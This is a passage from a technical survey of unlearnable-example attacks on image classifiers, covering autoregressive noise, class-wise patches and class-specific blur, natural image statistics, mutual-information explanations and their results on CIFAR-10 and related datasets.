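A convolutional layer multiplies each value in a window by the matching filter entry and adds up the products. On noise made with the same coefficients, the sum is

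$$(\beta_1x_{t-1}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8})-x_t=x_t-x_t=0.$$

The proof holds for any starting values and any window position, so the filter cancels every perturbation of its class at every position.

In the small example, the filter has 1 and ½ in the top row and −½ and −1 in the bottom row. It gives 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0 on the top-left window and 0 on the other three. A filter for a different rule, with ½ and 1 in the top row and the same bottom row, gives −3, 5, −3 and 1 on the same four windows.

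#### A network that needs no training

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used these filters to build a three-layer network whose weights they set by hand. The first layer applies one filter $f_i$ for each of ten processes and replaces negative responses with zero. The second layer keeps each filter's largest response anywhere in the image, and the third subtracts that response from 1. For a perturbation $\delta$, the score of class $i$ is therefore

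$$s_i=1-\max_p\,\max\big(0,\,(f_i\star\delta)(p)\big),$$

where $(f_i\star\delta)(p)$ is the filter's response at position $p$. The matching filter always scores 1, and any filter with a positive response somewhere scores less. In the small example, the two scores are 1 and −4. The team generated 5,000 perturbations from each of the ten processes, and the network classified all 50,000 correctly without any training.

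#### Why the coefficients sum to one

The hand-set network was looking at noise alone. In a poisoned image, the filters also respond to the photograph, which could hide the difference between classes. To limit this interference, the team scales the eight coefficients so that they sum to one. In an area of uniform brightness $v$, the filter's response to the photograph is then

$$v(\beta_1+\dots+\beta_8-1)=0.$$

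In flat areas, the matching filter therefore still gives zero, while the others respond to the noise. At an edge in the photograph, all the filters may respond. The hand-set network uses only the largest response of each filter, so these edges would probably make it fail on poisoned images. A trained network can combine responses from the whole image.

Scaling the coefficients also makes a randomly drawn process much more likely to be usable. Many processes produce values that grow without limit. Others converge so quickly that most of the noise is close to zero, so the team drew coefficients at random and tested them from three different starts instead of relying on the standard mathematical conditions for convergence. They also rejected a process if a filter they had already chosen responded too weakly to its noise.

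The search for ten classes took about 11 hours on one processor, far longer than generating patch noise. But it used no images or trained network, and the team reused the same coefficients for CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10.

### Accuracy with standard training

With standard augmentation, autoregressive noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 11.75% on CIFAR-10, 11.65% on STL-10, 6.77% on SVHN and 4.24% on CIFAR-100. The noise had a length of 1.0, or 3.0 for STL-10's larger images. Patches with 16 regions were slightly more effective on SVHN and CIFAR-100 but much less effective on STL-10. Error-minimising and error-maximising noise of the same length both left accuracy above 80% on SVHN.

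Shared per-pixel noise mostly failed on STL-10, possibly because the network was trained on each pattern too few times. Autoregressive noise never repeats a whole pattern, but its rule applies in each of the 8,836 possible 3×3 windows of a 96×96 colour channel. A single image therefore gives a filter thousands of examples of the same rule.

On CIFAR-10, autoregressive noise also gave lower accuracy than patches on all seven networks:

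| Network | Autoregressive noise (%) | 16 regions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.75 | 15.75 |
| VGG-19 | 12.35 | 19.86 |
| GoogLeNet | 9.24 | 12.97 |
| MobileNet | 15.17 | 19.67 |
| EfficientNet | 13.47 | 16.94 |
| DenseNet | 14.90 | 24.16 |
| ViT | 19.66 | 25.49 |

The result for ViT surprised Sandoval-Segura and colleagues because they had designed the noise for convolutional networks. The way ViT processes an image may explain the result. This version cuts the image into 4×4-pixel tiles, and its first layer computes weighted sums of the values in each. Four overlapping 3×3 windows fit inside a tile, so that layer can compute the same filter responses as a convolutional network, though at fewer positions.

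#### Fainter noise

When the team halved the length of the noise to 0.5, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 14.28%. At that length, patches are much less effective and shared per-pixel noise has no measurable effect. The team attributes the result to the matching filter, whose response stays at zero when the noise is scaled. This can only be part of the reason, because the other filters' responses to the noise shrink by half while their responses to the photograph stay the same, which makes the classes harder to tell apart.

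The noise also worked under a limit of ±8/255 on each value, where accuracy was 20.49%. This limit was tight for autoregressive noise. In *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) found that the largest change to any value in such noise of length 1.0 averaged 0.09, or about 23/255. To get below 8/255, the original team had to shrink each perturbation as a whole, which would leave a typical length of about 0.35. Clipping the largest values instead would have kept more of the noise but broken the rule that makes it predictable.

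#### What networks learn before the noise takes over

These results do not show how well the noise works against a victim who stops training early. In their 2023 study, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the same kind of noise. Clean accuracy peaked early, then fell to 13.77% by the end of training.

In their last-layer retraining test, the best ResNet-18 checkpoint reached 58.73%, about midway between the results for four colour regions and for shared per-pixel noise. So the network seems to learn more about the photographs before relying on autoregressive noise than before relying on colour regions, even though autoregressive noise does more damage in the end. This is consistent with the measurements in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, where the gradients from clean and autoregressive images still pointed in nearly the same direction after four epochs.

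However, the result depends on the network. Training on the noise raised ViT's score in this test by 23 points, to 60.53%, and VGG-16's by about one point, but lowered GoogLeNet's by eight.

### Noise that a linear classifier cannot separate

Yu and colleagues found that the perturbations of several effective attacks were almost perfectly linearly separable. In their 2023 study, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated this test on 11 attacks, including autoregressive noise. A linear classifier fitted about 100% of the perturbations from each of the other ten attacks but only 39.58% of the autoregressive ones, less than the 53.88% it fitted on clean images. An attack can therefore succeed without linearly separable perturbations.

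Adding the noise to photographs does not help a linear classifier either. The classifier fitted 53.97% of the poisoned images and 53.94% of the clean ones, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. It fitted 100% of the images poisoned with patches or shared per-pixel noise.

This happens because the starting values are equally likely to be positive or negative, and reversing all of them reverses the whole perturbation. Each class is therefore as likely to produce $-\delta$ as $\delta$, so its average perturbation is zero. In a linear classifier, if adding $\delta$ raises a class's score, adding $-\delta$ lowers it by the same amount. A convolutional network can avoid this problem because its later layers can use the size of a filter's response and ignore the sign.

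The 39.58% accuracy is still well above the 10% expected from guessing. Some of the difference is probably due to memorisation, since this is training accuracy and the classifier has 30,720 weights to fit 50,000 perturbations. The noise of different classes may also spread more widely in some directions than in others, which a linear classifier can exploit slightly.

This result also helps interpret the failure of reshaped noise, which had neither blocks nor a strong pattern common to the class. Autoregressive noise has no blocks either, and none of its energy is common to a class, compared with some in reshaped noise. Noise can therefore work without either property. Both kinds of noise use a different random rule for each class, but the rule in reshaped noise applies only once and links values across the entire image, while the autoregressive rule applies everywhere and links each pixel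 to its nearest neighbours.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that effective noise has to be simple, and that linear separability is only one kind of simplicity. This fits their results but is hard to test without a definition of simplicity, since autoregressive noise is simple for a network with 3×3 filters but complicated for a linear classifier.

### Blurring each class differently

In *CUDA* ("convolution-based unlearnable dataset"), Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023) poison images by blurring them instead of adding noise. They draw one random filter for each class and apply it to every image in that class.

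For CIFAR-10, the filter has 3×3 entries. One randomly chosen entry is 1, and the other eight are random numbers between 0 and 0.3. Each pixel becomes a weighted sum of the pixels in its window, and the poisoner then divides the whole image by its largest value to keep values between 0 and 1. The eight smaller weights add up to 1.2 on average, so one pixel contributes a little less than half of each sum. If the 1 is not in the centre of the filter, the picture also shifts by one pixel. For ImageNet photographs, the filters are 9×9 and have smaller random weights, up to 0.06.

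#### How the change depends on the image

Additive noise is the same whatever photograph it is added to, but the change made by a blur depends on the photograph. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, write the blurred image as $A_yx$, where $A_y$ is a matrix for class $y$. The change is then

$$A_yx-x=(A_y-I)\,x,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves an image as it is. The same class matrix produces a different change for every image.

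A single row of pixels with one sharp edge illustrates this. Filter A gives the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour weights of 0.2, 1 and 0.2. Filter B uses 0.1, 1 and 0.3. The values below include the final division, and the row continues unchanged on both sides:

```
original    0.20  0.20  1.00  1.00
filter A    0.20  0.31  0.89  1.00
filter B    0.20  0.37  0.94  1.00
```

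The two filters have the same effect in the flat areas, so the poisoner's choice of filter is visible only in the pixels next to the edge. In real photographs, the division can also change the overall brightness. Li and colleagues point out that blurred images also tend to have dark borders, which may give networks another cue.

#### Results

The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images after training on either clean or blurred images. The last column comes from Kim and Sandoval-Segura, who repeated the attack with the same filter settings but trained the networks differently.

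| Dataset | Clean data (%) | Blurred data (%) | Blurred data, repeat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.66 | 18.48 | 23.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.27 | 12.69 | 17.33 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 80.66 | 8.96 | 2.68 |

DeiT, a vision transformer, reached 24.85% on blurred CIFAR-10. The attack took 10.8 seconds to generate for that dataset.

Blurring removes detail, so it could lower accuracy just by making the images worse. To test this, Sadasivan and colleagues blurred all of CIFAR-10 with a single filter, drawn in the same way as the class-specific ones. ResNet-18 then reached 90.47% accuracy, about four points less than with clean images. Most of the accuracy lost with class-specific blur must therefore come from the differences between the classes' filters.

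The blur changes images much more than the additive noise in other attacks does. Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured an average length of 6.63 for the change to a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.99 for autoregressive noise. The blur is visible even in small images. Its success does not show that blurring uses a perturbation budget efficiently, and the accuracies in the table are not directly comparable with those for faint noise.

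#### A mathematical model of the blur

Sadasivan and colleagues also analysed a simplified version with two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Each image $x$ is a list of numbers with mean $y\mu$ and independent random variation. The best classifier for clean images is linear and only checks the sign of $\mu\cdot x$.

The poisoner then blurs each class with a filter of the form $[a_y,1,a_y]$. The best classifier for the blurred data has a boundary of the form

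$$x^\top\big(A_{-1}^{-2}-A_1^{-2}\big)x+b^\top x+c=0.$$

The first term contains products of pairs of entries, so it reflects how neighbouring values vary together. It disappears if both classes have the same filter. If the filters differ, the classifier uses this information, which is unrelated to the class of a clean image. The team proved that for any filter on one class, the poisoner can find a filter for the other that lowers the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

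The model shows how a blur can mislead a classifier, but it cannot predict the size of the effect on real images. Before the blur, neighbouring values in the model vary independently, unlike those in photographs.

Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that the changes made by the blur, like autoregressive noise, are not linearly separable. Their evidence is weaker because it comes from a t-SNE plot, which shows complex data in two dimensions. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warned in 2023 that linearly separable data can look inseparable in such a plot. Fitting a linear classifier to the changes would show whether they are linearly separable.

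### A regularity that small filters can find anywhere

Autoregressive noise and class-specific blur both create a relationship between neighbouring pixels that is the same throughout an image and differs between classes. A small convolutional filter can detect this relationship at any position. A filter that matches a class's autoregressive noise outputs exactly zero on that noise. With blur, no single response identifies the class, but how strongly filters that compare neighbouring pixels respond to edges depends on the blur.

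Random cropping therefore does little to hide either one. Shifting an autoregressive perturbation by four pixels both horizontally and vertically leaves 676 of its 900 windows per channel intact, and the autoregressive rule still holds exactly in each of them. A horizontal flip reverses the rule, so a network needs a mirrored copy of each filter, but that copy also works at every position.

Kim and Sandoval-Segura tested whether trained networks follow these regularities. They altered CIFAR-10 test images using either the rule for the correct class or the rule for the next class in the list:

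| Training data | Correct class's rule: accuracy (%) | Next class's rule: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive noise | 100 | 0 |
| Class-specific blur | 93.17 | 6.38 |

Sadasivan and colleagues obtained 99.91% and 2.53% in the same test of the blur. The autoregressive result is especially informative because every test perturbation came from new starting values. The network could not have relied on memorised patterns, so it must have learned something common to all the noise from a process. That does not prove it uses the same filters as the hand-set network, which also had no photographs to deal with.

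The type of photograph should affect how easily each method can be detected. Autoregressive noise is easiest to detect in flat areas, such as a clear sky, where the photograph does not interfere with the filters. The blur hardly changes those areas and is detectable mainly in detailed ones, such as dense foliage, where there are many edges to alter. That detail would also make the noise harder to detect.

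## Natural image statistics and the explanations for why correlation helps

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values in both photographs and patch noise. The evidence fits poorly with the idea that patches work because of this resemblance. Two other explanations fit better. Patches keep more of their pattern when augmentation shifts an image, and networks tend to learn them earlier in training. A fourth argument implies that patches should work less well than fine noise, because photographs hide smooth noise better.

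### How brightness varies across a photograph

Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, plotted the brightness values of pairs of points in natural images, with the points at three different distances from each other. Neighbouring values were strongly correlated, and the correlation weakened with distance.

A *power spectrum* describes the same regularity in terms of waves. Any image is a sum of waves that repeat a whole number of times down and across it. For an $N\times N$ image with values $x_{rs}$, the power of the wave that repeats $u$ times down and $v$ times across is

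$$P(u,v)=\left|\frac1N\sum_{r,s}x_{rs}\,e^{-2\pi i(ur+vs)/N}\right|^2.$$

The frequency is $f=\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, in cycles per image. Low frequencies correspond to broad gradients and high frequencies to fine detail. The powers of all the waves add up to the squared length of the image, so the spectrum shows how that total divides between coarse and fine structure.

Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, analysed six photographs from England and Greece that contained no artificial objects. The amplitude of the waves that make up each image fell roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is spatial frequency, so their power fell roughly as $1/f^2$. Doubling the frequency cuts the power of a wave to about a quarter, but the band from 4 to 8 cycles contains four times as many waves as the band from 2 to 4, so the two bands have about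 the same total power. Field expected the rule to hold only as a rough average, with exceptions such as images of a field of grass or the night sky.

In *Statistics of Natural Images*, Ruderman and Bialek obtained an exponent of 1.81 from 70 pictures of woods in New Jersey. They also averaged the contrast over blocks of up to 32×32 pixels and found its distribution kept the same shape at every block size. Photographs like these are *scale-invariant*, meaning their statistics look the same at any magnification. One common explanation is that scenes contain objects at all distances, so no single size stands out.

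The small images in poisoning experiments follow a similar rule. *Natural Statistics of Network Activations and Implications for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports a power law for 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, and *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) shows that power falls with frequency in CIFAR-10. The exponent for CIFAR-10 is less certain. *Image generation with shortest path diffusion* (2023) gives 2.1, and *Flicker-DDPM* (2026) gives 2.70. Doubling the frequency leaves 23% of the power under the first estimate and 15% under the second. The papers fitted the spectrum differently, which may explain the gap.

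The next table compares photographs with the two kinds of noise. The last column gives the calculated share of power, excluding overall brightness, in waves that repeat at most three times in each direction. These make up only 48 of the 1,023 remaining waves.

| Pattern, 32×32 pixels | Power at higher frequencies | Share in the coarsest waves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, exponent 2 | Falls steadily | 54 |
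| Photographs, exponent 2.7 | Falls steadily, but faster | 78 |
| Patch noise, 8×8 blocks | Falls unevenly, with gaps | 81 |
| Per-pixel noise | Stays the same on average | 5 |

The gaps occur where a wave repeats a whole number of times within a block, so it averages to zero there. At the lowest frequencies, patch noise has up to 64 times as much power as per-pixel noise of the same length.

### Does patch noise work because it resembles photographs?

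Yu and colleagues suggested that blocks might help because they introduce the local correlation found in natural images. This explanation holds only if patch noise shares the relevant statistics of photographs and networks learn patterns with those statistics more easily.

Like photographs, patch noise concentrates its power at low frequencies, but it has little else in common with them. Its blocks are all the same size, whereas photographs have no preferred scale. Averaging patch noise over areas larger than a block cancels much of it, because different blocks have unrelated values. Its edges also run only horizontally and vertically, along a fixed grid.

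Even noise with the right spectrum would not look like a photograph. Simoncelli and Olshausen generated random noise with the spectrum of natural images and found that it contained no edges or contours. They also did the reverse, adjusting a photograph until all its waves had equal power, a step called *whitening*. Its lines and edges were still obvious. Much of what makes a photograph recognisable therefore depends on relationships between pixels that pairwise correlations do not capture.

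The second premise has weaker support, because noise clearly does not need to resemble a photograph to work. Smooth low-frequency noise has a higher neighbour correlation than patches with the same number of random values, yet it was less effective, leaving ResNet-18 with higher peak accuracy. This comparison is not decisive, since the smooth noise may have been much weaker. Autoregressive noise is stronger evidence. Its neighbouring values can differ sharply, but at equal length it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy more than patches did on all seven networks. Altering a single pixel also works, although the change looks even less like a photograph.

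A $1/f^2$ spectrum could still help. A direct test would give each class one random pattern with this spectrum and compare these patterns with patches and per-pixel noise of the same length. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reported such a test.

A deeper problem is that a network can separate a shortcut from the image content only if the two differ. A poison that resembles the content too closely could therefore be weaker, as may have happened with the uniform tint.

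### How much of a pattern survives a shift

Standard augmentation shifts an image by up to four pixels in each direction. Suppose a detector compares each poisoned image with a fixed copy of the class pattern, called a *template*, by multiplying the values at each position and adding the products. The detector's response is strongest when the image is not shifted.

With 8×8 blocks, a horizontal shift of three pixels leaves five of every eight columns in their original block. The response falls to 5/8 on average, since the other columns now line up with unrelated values. For blocks of side $p$, the average share of the response that remains over all shifts in both directions is

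$$\left(\frac19\sum_{s=-4}^{4}\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{|s|}{p}\right)\right)^2.$$

This ignores the padded border. A random horizontal flip halves the result, because a mirrored pattern has no particular relation to the original template.

| Block side in pixels | Response left after shifts (%) | After shifts and flips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (per-pixel noise) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 |
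| 8 | 52 | 26 |
| 16 | 74 | 37 |

The order fits the patch-size experiment on ResNet-18, where peak accuracy rose steadily as the blocks shrank from 8×8 pixels to single pixels. This supports the argument only weakly, because nearly any measure of smoothness would put the block sizes in the same order.

A fixed template also exaggerates the damage, because a linear classifier trained on shifted images can learn a blurred version of the pattern, averaged over all 81 shifts. With a template of the same length as before, the average response becomes 63% for 8×8 blocks and 11% for per-pixel noise. Flips reduce these to 45% and 8%. Patches still have a large advantage, about sixfold instead of fortyfold.

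A convolutional network can compensate further, because its filters respond to small pieces of the noise wherever those pieces move. Flips are harder to compensate for, since most pieces then need a second, mirrored filter.

The argument therefore implies that networks will learn per-pixel noise more slowly, but not that the noise will fail. ResNet-18's results with class-wise noise on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, since per-pixel patterns and patches differ much more in peak than in final accuracy. However, augmentation cannot fully explain why some noise works, because autoregressive noise and single altered pixels both remain effective under augmentation without blocks.

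Training on both kinds of noise without augmentation would test whether shifts cause the difference in peak accuracy. If they do, most of the difference should disappear.

### Do networks prefer smooth or local patterns?

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues based their region noise on the idea that convolutional networks favour local features, and their low-frequency noise on the idea that networks favour slowly changing patterns. The evidence for the first idea is better.

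#### Two meanings of frequency

Rahaman and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. "Frequency" in *spectral bias* refers to how quickly the network's output changes as the whole input changes, whereas in the spectrum of an image it refers to how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel.

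A linear classifier that detects per-pixel noise has weights that vary sharply from pixel to pixel, while one that detects patches has weights arranged in blocks. Both are equally simple as functions of the input, because their outputs change at a constant rate as the input moves in any direction. A spectral bias toward simple functions of the input therefore gives no reason to expect a network to learn patches first.

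Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that deep networks generalise well partly because photographs change little within an object and abruptly at its boundary. Patches have a similar structure, while smooth waves lack the abrupt changes and per-pixel noise has them everywhere. If networks learn shortcuts with this structure more readily, patches should beat both, as they did in peak accuracy.

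However, the paper is about why networks generalise from ordinary images, not poisoned ones. Its argument also moves from images that are smooth across space to classifiers that are smooth functions of their input, but the linear example shows that these are separate properties. The argument also gives no reason to expect autoregressive noise to work, since that noise can change abruptly throughout the image.

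Training speeds do not support a simple preference for low frequencies either. As Sandoval-Segura and colleagues added higher-frequency waves to their smooth noise, networks generally learned it more slowly, as such a preference would predict. Adding regions to the patch noise also introduces finer detail, but networks generally learned that noise faster. Both changes increase the number of random values in each pattern, so neither isolates the effect of frequency.

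#### What averaging removes

Many networks shrink an image in stages, often by *pooling*, which combines neighbouring values into one. Average pooling over 2×2 squares affects the two kinds of noise very differently. The average of four independent values has a quarter of the variance of a single value, so per-pixel noise keeps a quarter of its power per pixel after one round and 1/64 after three.

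Patch noise with 8×8 blocks loses no power if the pooling squares line up with the blocks. If a shift misaligns them by one pixel in both directions, some squares cover two or four blocks, and the noise keeps 77% of its power. It keeps 89% on average over all the shifts in standard augmentation.

The image also keeps about 96% of its variance after one round of averaging if adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.95 and diagonal neighbours 0.93. The power of per-pixel noise relative to the image therefore falls by a factor of nearly four, while the relative power of patch noise stays almost the same.

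This calculation applies only if the network averages the raw pixels. ResNet-18 in its usual form for CIFAR-10 first applies 3×3 filters at full resolution. A filter can turn fine noise into a signal that averaging preserves, as in this row of pixels:

```
noise                           +2  −2  +2  −2  +2
average of neighbours             0   0   0   0
left value minus right value     +4  −4  +4  −4
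negative values set to zero      +4   0  +4   0
```

Averaging the noise directly gives zero. Taking differences first, then setting negative values to zero as the common ReLU activation does, leaves an average of 2. Pooling therefore hinders fine noise only until the early filters learn to detect it. Those filters are random at the start of training, which may give patches an advantage in the first epochs.

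#### Networks with and without local filters

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that local processing matters. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, they trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with autoregressive and error-minimising noise. Two of the networks were fully connected, so their first layer combined all the pixels at once instead of using small filters.

| Network | Clean data (%) | Autoregressive noise (%) | Error-minimising noise (%) |
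|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.45 | 17.41 | 24.17 |
| ViT-B | 90.92 | 24.16 | 27.35 |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68 | 73.33 | 26.30 |
| Three-layer, fully connected | 62.12 | 62.02 | 28.54 |
| Two-layer, fully connected | 56.15 | 56.75 | 32.50 |

Autoregressive noise had almost no effect on the fully connected networks, while error-minimising noise still cut their accuracy sharply. This is consistent with the idea that autoregressive noise works only on networks that apply the same local rule in many places.

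Local filters alone are not enough to make a model vulnerable, however. Autoregressive noise lowered the accuracy of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, by only about seven points. Its limited size or early pooling might have prevented it from learning the necessary filters, but the experiment does not separate these causes. ViT-B was vulnerable, probably because its first layer also works on small tiles of the image.

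A preference for local patterns can explain both patches and autoregressive noise, while a preference for low frequencies explains only the patches. Neither gives a precise prediction for class-wise per-pixel noise, which has distinctive local patterns that vary across the image.

### Why fine noise should be easier to detect

Natural image statistics also support an argument against patches. Photographs have the least power at high frequencies, so less image content obscures fine noise. A detector that makes full use of this should find per-pixel noise more easily than patches.

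Two neighbouring pixels show how this works. Suppose each has variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is 0.95, an illustrative value. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_1+x_2)=2(1+0.95)\sigma^2=3.9\sigma^2,$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_1-x_2)=2(1-0.95)\sigma^2=0.1\sigma^2.$$

If two neighboring pixels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95, their difference has 1/39 of the variance of their sum. A poisoner who adds 8/255 to both pixels, as in a patch, changes the sum by 16/255. Adding 8/255 to one and subtracting it from the other changes the difference by the same amount. If each pixel has a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.25$, which is typical of CIFAR-10, the first change is 0.13 of the sum's standard deviation and the second is 0.79 of the difference's, so the fine pattern is about six times as large relative to natural variation.

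The same reasoning extends to a whole image. If the image content had Gaussian statistics and the same statistics everywhere, the best detector for a pattern $v$ would have a squared signal-to-background ratio of

$$D^2=\sum_{u,v'}\frac{|V(u,v')|^2}{P(u,v')},$$

where $V$ contains the strengths of the pattern's waves, $P$ is the expected power of the image content, and $u$ and $v'$ count the cycles down and across. Noise counts for more where the image has little power. Under a $1/f^2$ spectrum, dividing by $P$ amounts to multiplying by $f^2$. The next table compares patterns of equal length on a 32×32 image.

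| Noise | Average $f^2$, weighted by power | Signal-to-background ratio, relative to patches |
|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel noise | 171 | 3.1 |
| Patches, 8×8 blocks | 17.9 | 1 |
| Smooth waves from a 4×4 block of values | 1.75 | 0.3 |

By this measure, per-pixel noise should be the easiest to detect. Patches come second because their sharp edges contain high frequencies that smooth waves lack. The calculation may help explain why patches did better than smooth noise, although the difference in noise strength may also be a reason.

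Zhu, Yu and Gao's results with linear classifiers agree with the ranking of per-pixel noise above patches, but the peak accuracy of deep networks follows the opposite pattern.

One reason could be that photographs don't have Gaussian statistics. Ruderman and Bialek found far more extreme contrast values than a Gaussian distribution would produce, even after local linear filtering. Sharp edges produce occasional large differences between neighbouring pixels, which can interfere with a detector of fine noise. The formula above is then not exactly optimal.

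A more important reason may be that the formula describes the best possible detector, which training still has to find. Suppose a linear classifier in the two-pixel example starts with zero weights and is trained by small gradient steps on squared error. For equal signals, the weights on the sum and the difference begin to grow at the same rate. But the best weight for the difference is up to 39 times larger, so reaching it can take up to 39 times as many steps. The classifier can use the difference from the start, but it gets the full benefit only after long training.

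Augmentation makes the fine pattern even harder to learn by moving it, and early averaging weakens it. The masking argument is therefore right about the information in the images but is a poor predictor of what a network learns first. It may still help explain why class-wise per-pixel noise can eventually dominate what the network learns so completely.

### How much a network learns before the noise takes over

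A network's final layer may already be using the noise, so peak accuracy alone doesn't show how much the network has learned about the photographs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2023 study with the last-layer retraining test, also called *deep feature reweighting*.

A high score means the network had already learned features that help classify clean photographs. The table gives the highest accuracy and lowest loss that any saved ResNet-18 reached on CIFAR-10 after retraining.

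| Training noise | Greatest ℓ2 length | Highest accuracy (%) | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, untrained network | – | 35.97 | 2.379 |
| Yu and colleagues' patches | 1.30 | 43.31 | 1.675 |
| One altered pixel | No limit | 47.70 | 1.697 |
| Four regions | 1.74 | 48.09 | 1.706 |
| Autoregressive noise | 1.00 | 58.73 | 1.531 |
| Class-wise per-pixel noise | 1.74 | 66.79 | 1.352 |

The comparison between four regions and per-pixel noise is the fairest because both patterns are class-wise and change every value by exactly 8/255. Training on the regions improved the score by 12 points over an untrained network, while training on per-pixel noise improved it by 31. The network trained on per-pixel noise had evidently learned much more image content before the noise corrupted its features.

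The different lengths do not explain the low score for Yu and colleagues' patches. Their noise was shorter than the per-pixel noise, so the network should have learned more from the photographs, but it learned less. It is less clear whether their patches or the four regions suppress image learning more, because the patches gave a lower accuracy but the regions gave a slightly higher loss.

If masking determined what a network learns first, per-pixel noise should have the lowest score, but it has the highest of the five.

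The intermediate score for autoregressive noise might mean that a local rule is easier to learn than an arbitrary pattern but harder than a flat colour. However, this noise was also much weaker, and a stronger version might have dominated training sooner.

A high score does not always mean that the network learned the noise slowly. Error-maximising noise had the highest score in the study, 69.99%, and the network's features generally improved throughout training even though ordinary test accuracy was very low. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which consists of real features that networks use for classification. Synthetic noise contains no such features, and with class-wise per-pixel and autoregressive noise, the network's useful features appeared only in the first epochs. For these two, the score more plausibly measures how much the network learned before the noise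 dominated training.

### Explaining the effect through mutual information

Zhu, Miao and colleagues propose a more general explanation for why poisons work. It concerns the *mutual information* between two quantities, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. For two random quantities $A$ and $B$, it is

$$I(A;B)=\int \log\frac{dP_{AB}}{d(P_A\times P_B)}\,dP_{AB}.$$

Here $P_{AB}$ is the joint distribution of the two quantities, and $P_A\times P_B$ is what it would be if they were independent, in which case the mutual information is zero. If both quantities record the same fair coin flip, the mutual information is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

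The team compared the features a network computes from clean images with those it computes from poisoned ones. They argue that effective poisons lower the mutual information between the two, so that what a network learns from poisoned images is of little use on clean ones. To support this, they argue that linear shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because linear classifiers trained on several kinds of poisoned CIFAR-10 images still reached over 30% accuracy on clean ones, while deep networks fell to about 10%.

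Mutual information is hard to estimate for features with many dimensions, so the team projected the features onto single lines and used histograms to estimate the information along them. Three other estimators gave different values but similar trends.

| Training data for ResNet-18 | Mutual information | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.7122 | 94.45 |
| Random noise | 0.6747 | 94.11 |
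| Error-minimising noise | 0.6400 | 24.17 |
| NTGA | 0.6126 | 23.11 |
| Error-maximising noise | 0.5871 | 11.21 |
| Autoregressive noise | 0.5622 | 17.41 |
| The team's own method | 0.4969 | 9.95 |

Across ten kinds of noise, including several not shown here, the drop in mutual information and the drop in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation falls to 0.57 without the two extremes, which are the ineffective random noise and the team's own method, which they designed to lower mutual information. Autoregressive noise is the clearest exception, with the second-lowest mutual information of the ten but only a middling effect on accuracy.

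Low mutual information could also be a result of successful poisoning instead of its cause. A network that has learned to rely on noise will produce features of poisoned images that depend on the noise, so those features will have less in common with features of clean images.

Experiments that deliberately lower mutual information are more persuasive. Adding a mutual information term to the objective for error-minimising noise lowered the estimate from 0.6400 to 0.5336 and accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%. The same change to error-maximising noise lowered accuracy from 11.21% to 10.01%. This shows that mutual information is a useful target for designing noise, though the extra term may also have changed the noise in other ways.

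Their own method relies on a theorem about how widely the features of poisoned images spread within a class. If the features of each class roughly follow a Gaussian distribution, the theorem gives an upper limit on the mutual information. One term of that limit is

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_Y\log\det\Sigma_Y,$$

where $\Sigma_Y$ is the covariance matrix of the features in class $Y$. The determinant gets smaller when the features cluster more tightly. With two independent features, reducing each variance from 1 to 0.1 reduces the determinant from 1 to 0.01 and lowers the term by 2.3. The team therefore optimised noise that makes images of the same class produce similar features.

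Mutual information does not necessarily fall when its upper bound does. The bound also contains a term for how unpredictable the poisoned features are given the clean features. The team treats this term as constant for a fixed noise-generation method and training procedure. It may change when a poisoner switches from per-pixel noise to patches, so the theorem cannot be used to rank the two.

The comparison of ten methods did not include patches either. The definition of mutual information does not depend on where pixels are, so their arrangement could matter only through the features that a particular network learns. Using the theory to explain why patches work sooner than per-pixel noise would require measurements of both after each epoch, with the same noise length and augmentation.

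## Which kinds of noise survive defences and changes in training

A victim who suspects poisoning can alter the images or the training routine to reduce the noise's effect. Every faint synthetic noise described so far fails against at least one such defence. Patches remain more effective than per-pixel noise when the victim weakens the noise slightly or blends neighbouring pixels, but JPEG compression and several other methods defeat both. Autoregressive noise resists more defences, though JPEG compression and purification with a diffusion model still undo most of its effect.

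### Stronger augmentation

Like Cutout, CutMix covers a random part of each training image, but it does so with part of another image. Mixup blends two whole images. CutMix and Mixup also mix the two labels in the same proportions. Fast AutoAugment applies combinations of changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, that a search algorithm chose because they improve accuracy on ordinary data.

Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 with each of these. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

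| Augmentation | Patch noise (%) | Error-minimising noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 10.6 | 18.9 |
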